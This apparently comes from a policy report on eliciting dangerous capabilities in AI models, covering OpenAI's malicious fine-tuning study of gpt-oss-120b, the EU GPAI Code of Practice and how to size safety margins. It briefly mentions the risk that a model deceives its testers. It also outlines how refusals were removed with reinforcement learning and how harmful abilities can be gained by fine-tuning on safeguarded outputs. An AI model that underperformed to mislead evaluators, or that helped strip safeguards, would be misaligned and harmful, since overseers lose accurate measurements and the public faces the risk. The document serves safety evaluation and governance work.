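When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can repeat the test as elicitation improves and restrict the model if its score becomes dangerous. According to Redwood Research, this lets the red team keep up with most malicious users, because it reads the same published research. An open-weight model can be retested too, but by then people have copies that the developer can't change. The original test must therefore allow for elicitation methods that don't exist yet, and no red team can anticipate every method that others might invent.

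Refusals offer little extra protection once a model's parameters are public, so the argument that it is safe to release has to depend mainly on the model lacking dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

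The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in each subject with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges.

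The biology results show why testing the released version isn't enough. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training had targeted that weakness.

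The training made little difference in hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. Three other ways of raising the score, including supervised fine-tuning, each added at most four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

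Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on average in further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject.

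This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but it has weaknesses, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might gain more by pretraining the model further on hazardous material. Many of the hacking failures came from poor use of time and tools, which better software might fix. OpenAI also designed the study, ran most of the tests and judged the result good enough, so independent replication would add a good deal of confidence.

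The company also asked how much the release would add to the danger from models already public. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss, before malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest, but the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

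The study acknowledges that comparing each release only with its predecessors can miss a large cumulative rise. If ten successive open-weight models each raise the best available score by three points, every release looks like a small step, but the total rise is 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, beyond which even a small increase is too much.

An open-weight model can become more dangerous because of models released after it. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that open models can gain stronger harmful abilities when fine-tuned on the outputs of safeguarded models. A developer that tests its model in isolation could miss this risk.

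### What the rules ask for

The most detailed public rules on elicitation are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Developers of the most advanced models can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

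Companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match malicious users' ability to elicit capabilities, which is a human-bounding requirement. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, which is closer to a generalization-bounding requirement. Tests must use tools and scaffolds that match those the developer expects people to use.

The Code also says that testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. It gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for the tests for most of the serious risks.

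A table that the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025 lists the elicitation methods that companies reported using and compares some of them with the Code's requirements.

| | Helpful-only version | Repeated attempts | Tools and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Testers need access if one exists | Enough computing power for repeated runs, but no set number | Must match expected use |
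| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Used in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 5 in a virology test | Used in hacking tests; tools also in weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Used, but the company didn't specify in which tests | 12 on hacking challenges | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolds in unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported | 10 to 50 in hacking tests | Used in hacking tests |

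The Future of Life Institute found no such reports from the other five companies it examined, including Meta and xAI. The entries for the three companies describe what they did with models from 2025, and the companies' later policies may require something different.

The numbers of attempts are too small to rule out rare successes. Twelve failures on one problem are consistent with a success rate of up to 22%, and 50 failures with a rate of up to about 6%. A whole test provides more evidence because it contains many problems, but a malicious user may need to solve only one.

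The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that stop working, but companies choose its size. Some company policies have used numerical thresholds. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold for concern if it passed half of the tasks. This kind of rule is cautious because it counts an ability even when it is unreliable.

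Under the Code, developers also have to keep testing after release, running lighter tests at trigger points that may depend on time, new tools or how much computation users can use. They must give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to its least restricted version. Retesting works only if it is frequent enough. If elicitation methods add about two points a month and the margin is 20 points, a developer that waits a year may find that the model crossed the threshold two months earlier.

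Two parts of the Code don't account well for latent capabilities. One exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from independent testing if, among other conditions, they score no higher than an earlier model on lightweight benchmarks. But two models with equal scores on these benchmarks can have very different latent abilities. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring that there be no known differences likely to increase the risk, but an unknown latent ability would not count.

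The other part is the list of responses to an unacceptable risk, which includes withdrawing or recalling a model. The developer of an open-weight model may be able to do little more than remove its own download page.

### How large should the margin be?

A critic could object that these precautions have no limit. If a model counts as unsafe whenever somebody might find a better method of bringing out its abilities, then every model is unsafe, including weak ones that have been public for years. Test results would then not affect the decision, and developers would have little reason to test carefully. People would also lose the benefits of models that could never have done the harm.

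The objection is valid against an unlimited margin, which the Code doesn't require. The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained", which excludes methods that are merely conceivable. This definition would be easier to apply if the Code also described the people whose efforts a test must match. It does this for security against theft, where one type of attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For elicitation, companies derive the attacker from their own risk scenarios, so two companies could test similar models against very different attackers.

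Records of past mistakes could help set the margin. The Code says the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose a developer retests 20 of its older models a year after release, using the best methods then available. If 19 score at most 15 points higher than before and one scores 30 points higher, a margin of 15 points would have been enough for 95% of them.

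Old open-weight models offer another check on a proposed margin. Thousands of people have had years to fine-tune them and build software around them, a much longer test than any developer could run. If the margin implies that most of these models can do something nobody has got them to do, it is probably too wide. The check is imperfect because people who succeed at something harmful may keep quiet about it.

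A developer can rely more on such records if it can correct a mistake later. With a closed model, it might accept the 15-point margin and retest every few months. It can't recall the weights of an open-weight model after release, so it should allow for at least the 30-point case, and for the possibility that a new kind of method brings a larger gain than any in the record.
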